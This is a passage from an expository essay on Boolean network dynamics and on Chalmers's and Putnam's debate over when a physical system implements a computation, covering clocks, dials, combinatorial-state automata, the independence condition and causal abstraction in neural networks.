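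Zapata-Cortés and Aracena (2025), in *Hamiltonian dynamics of Boolean networks*, derive a stronger conclusion for binary networks that pass through all their states and end in a fixed point, namely that every component influences every other, directly or through intermediaries. Suppose some of the components formed a group with no arrows coming in from the rest. The group would run by itself as a smaller network, and it would have to keep cycling through all its own states for the whole network to visit every state. But the group must stop when the whole network reaches the fixed point, which contradicts the cycling. No relabelling can therefore turn such a machine into a cascade, although the ring of eight states, which has no fixed point, can be relabelled as the counter.

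In the same machines, at least one component must also depend on every component. The start of the path is the only state without a predecessor, so exactly one state has two predecessors. Let j be a component in which the start state and the state with two predecessors differ. If the transitions formed a bijection, exactly half of the states would give j the next value 1. Here the number is one more or one less than half. With two or more components, half the number of states is even, so this number is odd. But if j did not depend on some component i, the states that give j the next value 1 would come in pairs that differ only in i, and their number would be even.

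### When each component has few inputs

Components in real networks often respond to only a few others, and Aracena and colleagues ask which diagrams such networks can have. Counting shows that if each component has at most d inputs, for a fixed d, most bijective diagrams are impossible.

The transition diagram of a bijection consists of separate cycles, and the lengths of the cycles describe it completely. With n bits the lengths add up to 2ⁿ, so there are as many diagrams as there are ways to write 2ⁿ as a sum of positive whole numbers, disregarding order. By the Hardy–Ramanujan formula, that number is approximately

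exp(π√(2·2ⁿ/3)) / (4·2ⁿ·√3),

and its logarithm grows exponentially with n. Networks with few inputs are much scarcer. Each component has at most C(n, d) possible sets of d inputs and 2^(2^d) possible rules for each set, where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d things from n. With 20 bits and at most three inputs per bit, this gives fewer than 10¹¹⁰ networks, while there are more than 10¹¹³³ bijective diagrams. All but a minute fraction of the diagrams therefore have no labelling that gets by with three inputs per bit.

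Unlike the count, other results identify the impossible diagrams. If a network is not the identity and no bit has more than d inputs, at least 1/2^d of its states lead to a different state. This is because a bit that changes in one state also changes in every other state where that bit and its inputs have the same values. A 100-bit network that swaps two states and leaves all the others fixed must therefore have a bit with at least 99 inputs.

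A similar restriction applies to the rank of a network, which is the number of states that have a predecessor. Aracena and colleagues prove that a network that isn't a bijection has rank at most

qⁿ − (n + log_q 2)/(d + log_q 2)

for components with q values. In the binary case, this means that at least (n + 1)/(d + 1) states have no predecessor. With 100 bits and three inputs per bit, there must be at least 26 such states. The proof relies on divisibility. The next values of a group of m components depend on at most md components, so the number of states that lead to any given pattern of values in the group is a multiple of 2^(n−md). A network with only a few unreachable states would violate this.

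A network can have long cycles even if each component has few inputs. For every n ≥ 2, Aracena and colleagues construct a network of n binary components, each with at most two inputs, that has one fixed point and a single cycle through all the other states. For three components, the rule is (x₀, x₁, x₂) → (x₂, x₀ xor x₂, x₁). The state 000 is fixed, and the other seven form the cycle 100 → 010 → 001 → 110 → 011 → 111 → 101 → 100.

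The construction treats a state as a polynomial x₀ + x₁α + x₂α², with arithmetic modulo 2 and the rule α³ = α + 1. One step of the network multiplies this polynomial by α. Each coefficient moves up one place, except that x₂ would move to α³, which the rule replaces with α + 1, so x₂ contributes to the first two places instead. Each new coefficient therefore depends on at most two old ones, its lower neighbor and the top coefficient. The same is true for longer polynomials. With a suitable choice of rule, the powers of α run through all the nonzero polynomials before they repeat.

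Adding the one missing state to the cycle is hard. Two inputs per bit are no longer enough for three or more bits, as the ring of eight states illustrates. It is not known whether some larger fixed number would be enough for every n, a question Aracena and colleagues call "embarrassingly simple". Aracena and Zapata-Cortés conjecture that the required number of inputs per bit grows at least in proportion to n.

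A proof covers networks in which every loop passes through one particular component, such as shift registers. It shows that if all the states of such a network form a single cycle, and the network has n ≥ 3 bits, some bit must depend on all n. The proof starts from a register that rotates its bits, which has an even number of cycles when n is at least 3. Exchanging the successors of two states either splits one cycle into two or joins two into one, so each exchange changes the number of cycles by one. A series of such exchanges turns the rotation into any other bijective shift register. If the feedback rule ignores even one bit, the number of exchanges is even, so the number of cycles stays even and the states cannot form a single cycle.

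Aracena and colleagues suggest that the same might hold for all bijections, so that any bijection with fewer than n inputs per bit would have an even number of cycles. Zapata-Cortés and Aracena give a five-bit counterexample, which they credit to Florian Bridoux. The machine runs through all 32 states in one cycle, yet each bit has at most four inputs because no bit depends on itself. It does not refute the original conjecture, since four inputs out of five is still a large proportion.

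If the full cycle is labelled with a Gray code, in which each step changes just one bit, then some bit in an n-bit machine must have at least log₂ n inputs, or ten for a machine with 1,024 bits. No fixed limit on inputs per bit can therefore hold for Gray codes on machines of every size, but other labellings of the same cycle might need fewer inputs.

### From the graph back to the diagram

The dependency graph does not fix the transition diagram either. If a graph of two-valued components contains a loop, some networks with that graph have no fixed point and others have at least two. *Period Piece* (Bridoux, Gadouleau and colleagues, 2026) shows that deciding whether a given graph can produce a binary network with exactly one fixed point is NEXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can answer the question for every graph in polynomial time. With three or more values per component, the answer is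 always yes.

These mathematicians' usual example is a gene network, where biologists often know roughly which genes affect which but do not know the dynamics. They make no claims about minds, but their theorems limit what anyone can infer about a system's organization from its transitions. The transition diagram of a binary network with five or more components never determines the dependency graph, unless the network is constant or never changes state. Knowing that a network has many components, each with only a few inputs, is enough to exclude nearly all bijective diagrams without observing any transitions.

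## Why a mapping of whole states loses the parts

A transition diagram leaves most dependencies among parts open, so a theory that ties minds to whole-system transitions cannot require a mind's parts to depend on one another in any particular way. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that almost any physical system would meet such a theory's requirements. Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's argument fails as stated. He then repaired it twice to find which requirement would block it, and settled on one about the system's parts.

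### Putnam's rock

Putnam's example is a machine without inputs that alternates between two states, A and B. He claims that any ordinary object, such as a rock, implements this machine during any stretch of time, such as the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07.

The argument uses the rock's maximal states, which specify its physical makeup in perfect detail. According to Putnam, an ordinary object is never in the same maximal state twice, because radiation from natural clocks keeps reaching it. Let s₁ be the set of maximal states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. Since no maximal state recurs, no two of these sets overlap. Let a be "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and b be "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". Minute by minute, the rock is in a, b, a, b, a, b and a. If a counts as A and b as B, the rock has gone through ABABABA, as the machine would.

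The same method works for any finite-state automaton without inputs. We pair the rock's successive states with the machine's, then group the rock states that are paired with the same machine state. Rocks would therefore have minds if implementing the right automaton were enough for having one.

One could object that the state *a* is a list of unrelated states rather than a genuine one, but Chalmers does not rely on this objection. If having a mind is an objective matter, the line between natural and unnatural states would have to be objective too, and he sees no such line that could do the job. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, adds that legitimate physical states are often disjunctions as well. In a personal computer, for example, the same state can consist of electrical signals in various components at different locations.

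Chalmers objects instead that the rock merely happened to make these transitions during those seven minutes. Implementation requires that if the system were in a, however it got there, it would go into b. With slightly different surroundings at 12:03, the rock might have gone from a into a state on neither list. Putnam argues that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next, but he takes the outside influences during the next minute as given. Chalmers regards this as no more interesting than taking the next state itself as given.

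The rock also fails if the machine has states that never come up. Suppose that C leads to D and D leads to A. A run of ABABABA includes neither C nor D, so Putnam's construction assigns them no physical states. We could pick some states that the rock was never in, but we would have no reason to think that the rock would go from "C" to "D". The construction matches a trace, meaning the states the machine goes through on one run, and an automaton is more than one of its traces. (Philosophers disagree about whether transitions that never happen can matter to experience, and Chalmers cites Tim Maudlin's argument that they cannot.)

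### A clock and a dial

The 1996 paper shows that a slightly better-equipped rock satisfies the counterfactuals used to answer Putnam. Sprevak reports that philosophers at the time generally considered that answer decisive, and that Chalmers himself had thought the counterfactuals were sufficient.

The rock needs a clock, which is a subsystem that reliably runs through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. It also needs a dial, which is a subsystem with many settings that stays wherever someone puts it. In the earlier machine, A leads to B, B leads to A, C leads to D, and D leads to A. The table pairs each combination of clock state and dial setting with one of the machine's states.

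| Clock state | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | B | B |
| 5 | A | A |

As the clock advances, the system moves down a single column. The physical counterpart of A is the disjunction of all combinations marked A, and likewise for the other states. Every transition now has counterfactual support. If the dial were at 2 when the clock was in state 1, the system would be in C and would reliably go on to D.

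The recipe works for every FSA without inputs. We start a run from any state, and if some states have not come up, we start another run from one of them with a new dial setting. The clock must never run out of states, because a last state would have no successor. Chalmers thinks most continuous systems probably contain such clocks. Marks on a rock can serve as a dial. Sprevak notes that one could also put a wristwatch inside the system.

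A watch is therefore enough to implement the ring of eight states that the counter and the shift register share. We map its successive states onto the eight states in order, starting again from the first after the eighth. The dial isn't necessary here, because a single run includes all eight states.

Chalmers concludes that finite-state automata (FSAs) without inputs are the wrong formalism for describing a mind. Their state diagrams consist of unbranching paths that end in cycles, and a clock with a dial has as much structure. He remarks that a wind-up toy or a videotape of his life could go through a single fixed sequence of states, but that cognition requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way.

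### A record of the inputs

Inputs allow an automaton's path through its states to branch. Putnam conceded that a rock does not implement every finite-state automaton with inputs and outputs, because a system must give the right outputs for its inputs. But he claimed that any system that does so implements the automaton, whatever happens inside it. Functionalism would then imply behaviorism, the doctrine that having a mind is just having certain behavioral dispositions.

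A clock and a dial are not enough to establish this claim, because they go through the same states whatever the input, while the FSA's next state has to depend on the input. Lumping states together no longer works either, because two input histories may leave the system in the same physical state when the FSA should be in different states, and then no mapping can be right for both.

Chalmers gets around the problem by adding an input memory, a subsystem that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. A paper roll that records each input is enough. The mapping takes a roll with the inputs i₁, …, iₙ to the state that the FSA would reach from a chosen starting state S after those inputs. Each new input adds an entry to the roll, and the longer roll corresponds by definition to the FSA's next state. Every transition therefore holds, including those for inputs that never arrive.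 If the FSA has states that it cannot reach from S, additional dial settings cover them.

Every system with a dial, an input memory and the right dependence of outputs on inputs implements the FSA. In Chalmers's example, two machines behave identically. One outputs zero whatever the input. The other receives a number and checks exhaustively whether it is prime, but outputs zero at every step and again at the end, whatever the result. If we add a dial and a paper roll for input memory to the simple machine, it implements the prime tester.

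If the prime tester tries the divisors 2, 3, 4 and so on, one for each blank input, then a roll with the number 91 and six blanks corresponds to the state in which the tester has just found that 7 divides 91. But the simple machine has only recorded its inputs, without dividing anything, and all the arithmetic is in the definition of the mapping.

Chalmers finds the result counterintuitive but accepts it for FSAs. It nearly reduces functionalism to behaviorism, because any two people who behave alike would be mentally alike if both carried video cameras and dials. The same would be true of a person and an infinite lookup table with the same behavior.

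He also argues for the same conclusion without using extra equipment. If two states of an FSA would lead to the same outputs whatever inputs came next, they can be merged without changing its behavior. By a standard theorem, merging such states reduces all FSAs with the same input–output dependencies to the same minimal FSA. Any system that implements one of the original FSAs also implements the minimal one. The prime tester reduces to a one-state machine that always outputs zero. Suppose that when a simpler automaton is enough to produce a system's behavior, any further structure is only implementational detail and contributes nothing to the system's mind. Any two systems with the same behavior would then have the same mental properties. A functionalist who wants to avoid behaviorism must reject that assumption or stop using FSAs as the basis for cognition.

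In *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith describes a wider family of arguments, by Chalmers, Putnam and others, that pose the same dilemma. According to these arguments, a functional description of the kind used in the philosophy of mind either applies trivially to any complex system or merely describes behavior.

### States without structure

One possible fix is to require that the mapped states be causally relevant to what the system does. The paper roll would fail this requirement because it has no effect on the output. Chalmers leaves this option open but doubts it would work, because the prime tester's calculations have no effect on its output either.

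He attributes the problem to the states of FSAs, which he calls monadic because they have no internal structure. The definition of implementation requires only that each whole state lead to the right whole state. Anything with enough distinguishable states can meet that requirement if they can be grouped in whatever way fits the transitions. In a brain or a Turing machine, by contrast, a state has parts, and what happens next depends on how the parts affect one another.

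This was his reason for introducing the CSA. As a CSA, the prime tester might have separate elements for the number under test, the divisor and the remainder, and an implementation would need a part for each. If someone changed the divisor from 7 to 12 while the number stayed at 91, the next remainder would have to be 7 instead of 0. Nobody can make that change to the paper roll, because it has no part that holds the divisor.

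Even without inputs, a CSA specifies how components would respond if other components were in different states. Chalmers considers a person who is blind, deaf and paralyzed, and who might therefore seem to have a mind without inputs or outputs. A CSA can still describe this person's brain in a nontrivial way, because if one neuron were in a different state, other neurons would respond differently.

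Having many transitions does not by itself make a CSA hard to implement. In a paper written in 1993, Chalmers considered a CSA with 1,000 elements of ten values each. Each of its 10¹⁰⁰⁰ state vectors must lead to the right successor, so he put the chance that an arbitrary set of states would satisfy this requirement at less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰). Yet the corresponding FSA has just as many states and transitions, and if there are no inputs, a clock and a dial implement it. Chalmers's calculation applies when we choose the physical states without regard to the transitions, whereas Putnam's method chooses them afterwards to fit the transitions. To rule out Putnam's method, an account of implementation has to restrict which mappings count, and writing the states as vectors does not do that by itself.

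### Substates made from global states

The independence condition requires each element of a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. Chalmers shows that without this condition, any system that implements the corresponding finite-state automaton (FSA) would also implement the CSA.

Replacing each state vector of a CSA with a single unstructured state, while keeping all the transitions, gives the corresponding FSA. If a physical system T implements this FSA under a mapping f, we can define t(i, j) as the disjunction of all the states of T that f maps to a vector in which element i has the value j. For each element i, the states t(i, 1), t(i, 2) and so on exclude one another and together cover every state of T, so T always has exactly one "value" for each element.

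T's transitions automatically satisfy the CSA's rules. When the values of T form a certain vector, f maps T's present state to that vector. Because T implements the FSA, this state reliably causes a state that f maps to the next vector. By definition, that next state belongs to exactly the disjunctions that give each element its correct next value. T therefore meets every condition for implementing the CSA except the independence condition. Conversely, any system that implements the CSA also implements the FSA if we ignore the division into elements. So without the independence condition, the two sets of requirements are equivalent.

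For the dial with four settings, A, B, C and D, the substates are only groups of settings. Under the first coding of the two-bit register, the "left bit" is 1 when the dial is at C or D, and the "right bit" is 1 when it is at B or D. Under the second coding, the left bit is 1 at B or C instead. The same dial would therefore implement both CSAs, although one has a dependency graph with one arrow and the other has a graph with four.

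The ring of eight is a more extreme case. Without the independence condition, a watch hand would implement all 5,040 three-bit machines on the ring, which have 120 different organizations among them. Knowing that a system implements a certain CSA would then add nothing to what the ring already implies about its dependencies.

Sprevak makes a similar point with prime numbers. We can encode a vector of numbers as a single number by using its elements as exponents of successive primes. For three bits, the number is 2^x₁ · 3^x₂ · 5^x₃, so 110 becomes 6 and 101 becomes 10. The counter then runs through 1, 2, 3, 6, 5, 10, 15 and 30. Each number has only one prime factorization, so anyone can recover the bits from it. Unless something else makes the vector notation matter, a CSA and its FSA are the same automaton in different notations. For this reason, Sprevak considers the independence condition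 the most important element of Chalmers's account.

### The counter's bits inside the shift register

The shift register from the earlier comparison is a good test because it has three separate bits, which are different from the counter's bits. The pairing of the two machines' states assigns each state of the shift register a value for each counter bit. In the table, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the shift register's bits.

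| Bit of the counter | Shift-register states in which it is 1 | Its value in terms of x₁, x₂ and x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Bit 1 | 001, 101, 111, 100 | The majority of x₁, not x₂ and x₃ |
| Bit 2 | 010, 101, 110, 100 | Not x₃ if x₂ is 1, otherwise x₁ |
| Bit 3 | 011, 111, 110, 100 | x₂ if x₃ is 1, otherwise x₁ |

In the counter, the first bit flips at every step. In the shift register, the majority value of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ also flips at every step, since the four states in which it is 1 all lead to states in which it is 0, and vice versa. These two groups of states form a preserved partition, a division of the global states into blocks in which all the states in a block move to the same next block. We can therefore predict every later value of the majority from its current value alone. This regularity is a real feature of the register's behavior, but no single part holds the majority value, which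 depends on all three bits. The values that stand for the counter's second and third bits also depend on all three.

The difference becomes practical if we try to change the counter's first bit and nothing else. On the counter itself, we always change the same flip-flop. On the shift register, what we have to change depends on the state:

| Present state | State we have to produce | Bits of the shift register that change |
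|---|---|---|
| 000 | 001 | The third |
| 010 | 101 | All three |
| 011 | 111 | The first |
| 110 | 100 | The second |

Changing one bit of the shift register also does not correspond to changing one bit of the counter. Flipping the shift register's first bit at 000 gives 100, which stands for 111 on the counter, so all three of the counter's bits change.

An engineer could connect a lamp to the shift register through a majority gate, and the lamp would blink exactly as the counter's first bit does. The value would then have its own component, but the rest of the machine would not depend on it. Flipping the counter's first bit always changes the next value of its second bit, whereas forcing the lamp on or off does not affect what the shift register does next.

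### Recoding in causal models

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, distinguish mappings that respect parts from mappings that do not. In their causal models, a rule determines each variable's value from the values of other variables. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the abstract model corresponds to its own group of variables in the detailed model, with a separate mapping for each group. This requirement resembles Chalmers's independence condition. A translation, by contrast, may be any one-to-one recoding of the total states.

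One example is a circuit that compares two pairs of inputs. The variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs match, B₂ is 1 if the last two match, and the output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ match. A second circuit computes B₁ and the output but has no variable for B₂. A translation can turn the second circuit into the first, because B₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ matches the output. But to imitate fixing B₁ in the first circuit, an experimenter must both fix B₁ in the second and rewire its output variable to depend only on the last two inputs.

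Mild recodings are useful in research on artificial neural networks. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network that had learned this comparison task, researchers could not find groups of neurons that matched the circuit's variables, but found a match after rotating the space of activity patterns in a layer. Completely free recodings bring back Putnam's problem. Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under reasonable assumptions, for any neural network and any algorithm, some mapping matches the two. In Geiger and colleagues' summary, the network must give the right outputs, be large enough for the algorithm to fit, and have layers that transform their inputs roughly one-to-one. Such a layer loses no information about the input, so it serves the same purpose as Chalmers's paper roll.

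Geiger and colleagues are still inclined to count such mappings as implementations. With such a mapping, an experimenter can in principle control the network in every way the algorithm implies, and anyone who wants more can require that the mapping also help predict the network's behavior in new situations. This policy is reasonable if the aim is a good explanation, since what makes an explanation good depends partly on who needs it. It is less helpful to a theory on which implementing a computation is enough for having a mind, because whether something has a mind should not depend on which descriptions of it are useful to other people.

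### What the independence condition adds

Chalmers's independence condition requires a mapping to determine each element's value from that element's own region, not from the whole system. Under this condition, if the three flip-flops of the counter circuit are the elements, the circuit implements only the 24 CSAs on the ring that are component-wise isomorphic to the counter.

Putting the components in separate regions is not enough. The counterfactuals must also hold, meaning that the system would go into the right next state however it came to be in its present one. Suppose the four-setting dial raises and lowers two flags, so that the left flag is up at C and D and the right flag is up at B and D. The flags occupy different places and, as long as only the dial moves them, show what the two-bit register would show. But if someone raises the left flag by hand while the dial is at A, the flags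 read 10, the code for C. On input 0 the register would go from C to B, but the dial stays at A and the flags return to 00, so the flags do not meet the requirement.

A mapping that meets all these requirements preserves the dependency graph. Each element of the CSA has its own part in the physical system, a separate mapping for each part sends its physical states to the element's substates, and every combination of the parts' states is possible. Formal states that differ in one element therefore correspond to physical states that differ in one part, much as under a component-wise isomorphism. So changing the substate of part j alone can change the next substate of part i exactly when the CSA has an arrow from j to i.

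This result depends on each of the assumptions. If the mapping for one element involved several parts, as the majority does in the shift register, changing that element alone might require changing all of them. If two parts always moved together, like two switches on one rod, no two possible states would differ in just one of those parts, so we could not run the test for an arrow. If the transitions held only for states that actually occur, any state might follow the altered one.

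The match between the graphs holds for substates, not for every physical detail. If 4.8 volts and 5 volts both count as a 1, changing part j from one to the other may slightly alter the voltage in part i without changing the substate of either part. The CSA has no arrow for this influence. Still, any two systems that implement the same CSA under the independence condition are component-wise isomorphic at the level of substates.

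Chalmers concedes that his account still wrongly counts some astronomically large systems as implementing a computation. He also concedes that requiring components to occupy separate regions may exclude ordinary computers that move their data around in memory.

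## Where the component condition is too weak or too strong

Chalmers's account wrongly counts some astronomically large systems as implementations of an automaton. These systems have separate parts, and each part responds correctly when another part changes, but they don't follow the automaton's rules in any ordinary sense. Each part records everything that has happened, and the mapping matches that record to whichever state the automaton's rules require.

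### A machine that only copies

Chalmers starts with an extension of the paper roll, in which every component keeps its own record of the inputs. If a system with three components holds the strings [a, b, c] and receives the input I, it goes to [aI, bI, cI], where aI is the string a with I added at the end. This doesn't work, because no component affects any other. If the strings stood for the bits of the counter, changing the first string would have no effect on the second, even though the counter's second bit depends on its first.

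In his next system, [a, b, c] goes to [abcI, abcI, abcI], so every component receives a copy of all three old strings and the input. Only one earlier state and input could have produced the new string. The mapping can therefore assign the string the value that the CSA would have produced from that state and input.

The counter has no inputs, so we can leave out I. This is how the copying machine "counts" from 110:

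| Step | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | State of the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 001 |
| 2 | 110110110 | 110110110 | 110110110 | 101 |

To interpret a string, we divide it into thirds, find the values that the thirds had in regions 1, 2 and 3, and apply the counter's rule for the region that now holds the string. At step 1, the string 110 stands for 0 in region 1, because the first bit flips from 1 to 0. It also stands for 0 in region 2, because 1 xor 1 is 0. It stands for 1 in region 3, because the first two bits were both 1, so the third flips from 0 to 1.

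Recombining strings from different histories no longer breaks the mapping. Suppose that at step 1 someone replaces the string in region 2 with 100, which stands for 1 there, so that the machine's state now stands for 011. At the next step every region holds 110100110, which stands for 1 in all three regions, and the counter also goes from 011 to 111. The copying machine will pass any such test as long as a mark between the copied pieces shows where each one begins.

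But each string is three times as long as the one before. After eight steps, when the counter completes its cycle, each region holds 6,561 digits, and after 100 steps the strings are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times their original length. More generally, if each of n components has k possible values at one step, each needs kⁿ at the next and k^(n²) at the one after. The space a value takes up grows with its number of digits, so the system grows by a factor of n at every step. With a billion components, it would need more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe by the ninth step.

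The machine could save space by shortening its strings, but it could safely discard only differences that don't affect the count. For example, to replace the string 110 in region 3 with 1, it would have to apply the counter's rule for the third bit. A copying machine that did this everywhere would be a counter. The copying machine is enormous because it leaves the calculation to the mapping.

Chalmers considers accepting such systems as implementations, since something that large might contain every computation, as Borges's Library of Babel contains every book. He also points out that if the right computational structure guarantees a mind only by natural law, nothing follows about systems that are merely logically possible. His principle of organizational invariance is a law of this kind, so the copying machine is not a counterexample to it. He still rejects the machine as an implementation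 because it lacks the right causal structure, and he suggests two ways to exclude it.

A uniformity clause would require a single uniform mechanism behind each formal transition, but it is hard to state the clause so that it has the intended effect. The copying machine does the same thing at every step, so its mechanism is about as uniform as a mechanism can be. But the collection of physical states that count as, say, 110 is not uniform, because it includes strings of many different lengths. The states of ordinary computers are also collections of this kind, because the same value can be in different places at different times.

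The other suggestion is a causal relevance clause. Each string in the copying machine is relevant to what happens next, since it goes into all three of the following strings, but it is less clear that the value it stands for is relevant. In region 1, the strings 110 and 100 both stand for 0, but they have different successors, and the difference persists in every later string. In a flip-flop, by contrast, slightly different voltages that count as a 1 lead to nearly the same result, because the circuit restores the signal. We could therefore require that physical states with the same formal value have nearly the same effects. This would exclude the copying machine and keep the flip-flop, but it might also exclude brains, if small differences inside a neuron can have lasting effects. Chalmers leaves both clauses for future work.

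### Trivial implementations of ordinary size

The copying machine would matter more if a smaller system could do the same, and Sprevak argues that even a rock can. He takes adjoining regions inside an ordinary object. Each region is an open physical system, so by Putnam's argument it implements any FSA we like. A mapping can pair the states of the borders between regions with whatever formal inputs and outputs we need. If each region takes its neighbors' states as inputs, the regions together go through the transitions of a CSA, with a separate region for each element.

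Sprevak says this argument is not hard to extend to counterfactuals, but he does not carry out the extension, which is the difficult part. If the regions implement the counter and someone changes the first region from a state that stands for 0 to one that stands for 1, the second region has to respond at the next step. Putnam's method assigns meanings only to the states that the regions actually pass through, so it gives no reason to expect the right response. According to Chalmers, a system that does not follow the CSA's rules can guarantee the right responses only if every component is sensitive to every difference in every other component. Such a system grows explosively, while a rock stays the same size.

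Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, also suggests that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations, much like those CSAs were meant to avoid. We can easily build something close to one by giving each of three regions its own clock and a copy of all three starting values. After five ticks, region 2 stands for the value the counter's second bit would have five steps after that start. Only the clocks grow, and the system gives the right sequence from every starting state. But if someone resets region 1 halfway through the run, region 2 keeps the old starting values and carries on as before. So the system implements the counter only if we ignore changes to single components during a run, which are the changes that dependency arrows describe.

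A counter built from lookup tables meets every condition but may still seem trivial. Each of its three bits looks up its next value in a table with eight rows, one for every combination of the bits. The bits depend on one another correctly, even after interventions, so this counts as an implementation. For Chalmers's 1,000-element CSA with ten values per element, each element would need a table of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, which no one could build. In principle, though, the component condition allows any amount of lookup within a component, because it concerns only how components affect one another. Someone who thinks the lookup matters to the mind has to divide the system more finely, so that the table rows become components too.

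### How much a rule can do

The definition of a CSA also sets no limit on how complicated an element's rule may be. Brown (2004), in *Implementation and indeterminacy*, objected that CSAs can therefore perform any computation in a single step. For example, a CSA could have 20 binary elements that hold a number and one more that takes the value 1 at the next step if the number is prime. This automaton does no division, and its dependency graph has an arrow from each binary digit directly to the answer, whereas a CSA that tries possible divisors one at a time has arrows to and from elements for the divisor and the remainder. Brown concludes that CSAs do not represent algorithms clearly.

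With infinitely many elements, a CSA could even "compute" something that no algorithm can. For example, element number m could become 1 if the m-th computer program eventually halts, and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program, but the definition of an infinite CSA allows this list of rules. Limiting the number of inputs per element would not exclude the example, because each of its rules gives a fixed value and has no inputs.

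Restricting how the rules are described would help. Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, discusses abstract state machines, a more flexible formalism whose axioms require a fixed, finite description to determine all transitions. An additional axiom keeps the machines within ordinary computation by allowing only plainly computable operations at the start. Together these axioms exclude the infinite CSA. The problem doesn't arise for finite CSAs, since each rule is a finite table, and Chalmers confines his 1996 discussion to them. The one-step objection also applies to finite CSAs, but it is less damaging to a theory of minds than to a theory of algorithms. The single-step CSA and the CSA that tries divisors are different automata with different dependencies, and a theory of minds can require the second.

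Sprevak raises a related objection to Chalmers's claim that any other kind of computer can be described as a CSA. A Turing machine has a head, whose states control what it does, and a tape, which holds the data. Engineers treat the two as different kinds of physical component, and they can often simplify one by making the other more complex. A CSA turns both into elements of one long vector, without distinguishing them. A Turing machine at square 1 also has to pass every square in between to read square 15,000, while any element of a CSA may depend directly on any other.

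One could label some elements "data" and others "control", and add intermediate steps for the movements of the head. Sprevak replies that this amounts to rebuilding the Turing machine inside the CSA, and that other architectures would need different, incompatible additions. His objection is strong if a CSA is supposed to express everything that computer scientists and psychologists want to know about a method of computing. But organizational invariance does not require that much. Its defenders can say that two systems with the same components and rules have the same experience, whether or not an engineer would call one of the components memory.

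Scheutz (2001), in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, rejects definitions of implementation that rest on an isomorphism between physical and computational states. He proposes bisimulation instead, a relation between states under which each system can match any step of the other and end up in a related state. The relation need not be one-to-one. Adding a fourth bit to the counter so that it counts up to 16 doubles its number of states, but the larger counter is still bisimilar to the original if we treat states that differ only in that bit as alike.

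Scheutz accepts that implementation then no longer distinguishes isomorphic systems from systems that are only bisimilar. He thinks this does no harm to computationalism but that the consequences for functionalism are unclear. They could be serious, because in a deterministic machine whose states have no labels except their outputs, two states are bisimilar whenever they would give the same outputs for all future inputs. A functionalist who adopted bisimilarity as the standard of sameness would therefore return to the minimal FSA, in which the prime tester has a single state.

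### Values without a fixed place

Requiring a separate region for every component excludes some ordinary computers. In a computer with virtual memory, a program's variable may move from one memory chip to another, depending on where there is free space. The machine keeps a pointer to the variable's current location. The variable therefore has no fixed region, and the same region may hold different variables at different times.

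Sprevak adds older examples of the same problem. In AM radio, signals at different frequencies share the same space. Early computers stored data as pulses traveling through a tube of mercury, and only their timing distinguished them. If a CSA's elements were frequencies or pulses, its components would vary separately without occupying separate regions.

Chalmers suggests a two-stage definition to handle pointers. First, the computer implements a complex CSA that has an element for each memory cell and each pointer. This CSA satisfies the original condition because the cells and pointers are in separate places. Second, the complex CSA stands in an appropriate relation to a simpler CSA, whose elements are the program's variables. The second stage involves no physics or causation, so Chalmers expects mathematics alone can specify the relation, but he doesn't say what it is.

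An unrestricted relation would bring back the mappings that the component condition was supposed to exclude. In the pairing of the counter with the shift register, the counter's third bit is x₂ if x₃ is 1, and x₁ otherwise. Here x₃ works as a pointer that selects between the cells x₁ and x₂. If any value found by following a pointer counts as a component, the counter's third bit is a component of the shift register.

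Requiring that each variable have a cell to itself at any given moment is still not enough. Suppose there are six cells, three that always hold 0 and three that always hold 1, and the pointer is a clock hand with eight positions. For each bit of the counter, the hand's position designates one of two cells, one holding 0 and the other 1. As the hand turns, the designated cells show the complete count. But if someone changes the cell that currently represents the first bit from 0 to 1, the next value of the second bit is unaffected. The relation must therefore also require that the simpler CSA's transitions still hold after a change in any cell.

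Some odd cases pass even this test. For example, a CSA with two bits, x and y, that exchange values at every step can be built in two ways. In the first device, two cells exchange their contents. In the second, the cells never change, and a pointer alternates between "x is in the first cell" and "x is in the second cell". Both devices satisfy the rules from every starting state and after any change to a cell. But in the first device each cell depends on the other, while in the second the cells and the pointer each depend only on themselves.

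If the second device is part of a larger machine that follows the pointer whenever it needs x, the pointer has a causal role, and we can reasonably say that the values have changed places. If nothing uses the pointer, the values change places only in our description. A satisfactory second stage would have to distinguish these cases, which seems to require a condition on the pointer's causal role. Chalmers hoped to keep conditions of that kind out of the second stage.

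### What makes something a part

A weaker condition than separate regions might require only that components be able to vary independently. This would allow frequencies and mercury pulses, since a transmitter can strengthen one signal without changing another. But the condition is too weak if independent variation means only that every combination of values is possible. The shift register's eight states represent all eight combinations of the counter's bits, so the bits meet this condition, although no single part of the register holds any of the bits.

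The strength of a radio signal at one frequency is a property of the whole wave, much as the majority value is a property of the whole register. But some devices act on single frequencies. A tuned circuit responds to one station regardless of what the others are broadcasting. This suggests counting something as a component if the system has a mechanism that can affect it, or respond to it, regardless of the state of the other components. By this standard, the majority value would count as a component only in a register with a majority gate, and only in relation to whatever the gate drives.

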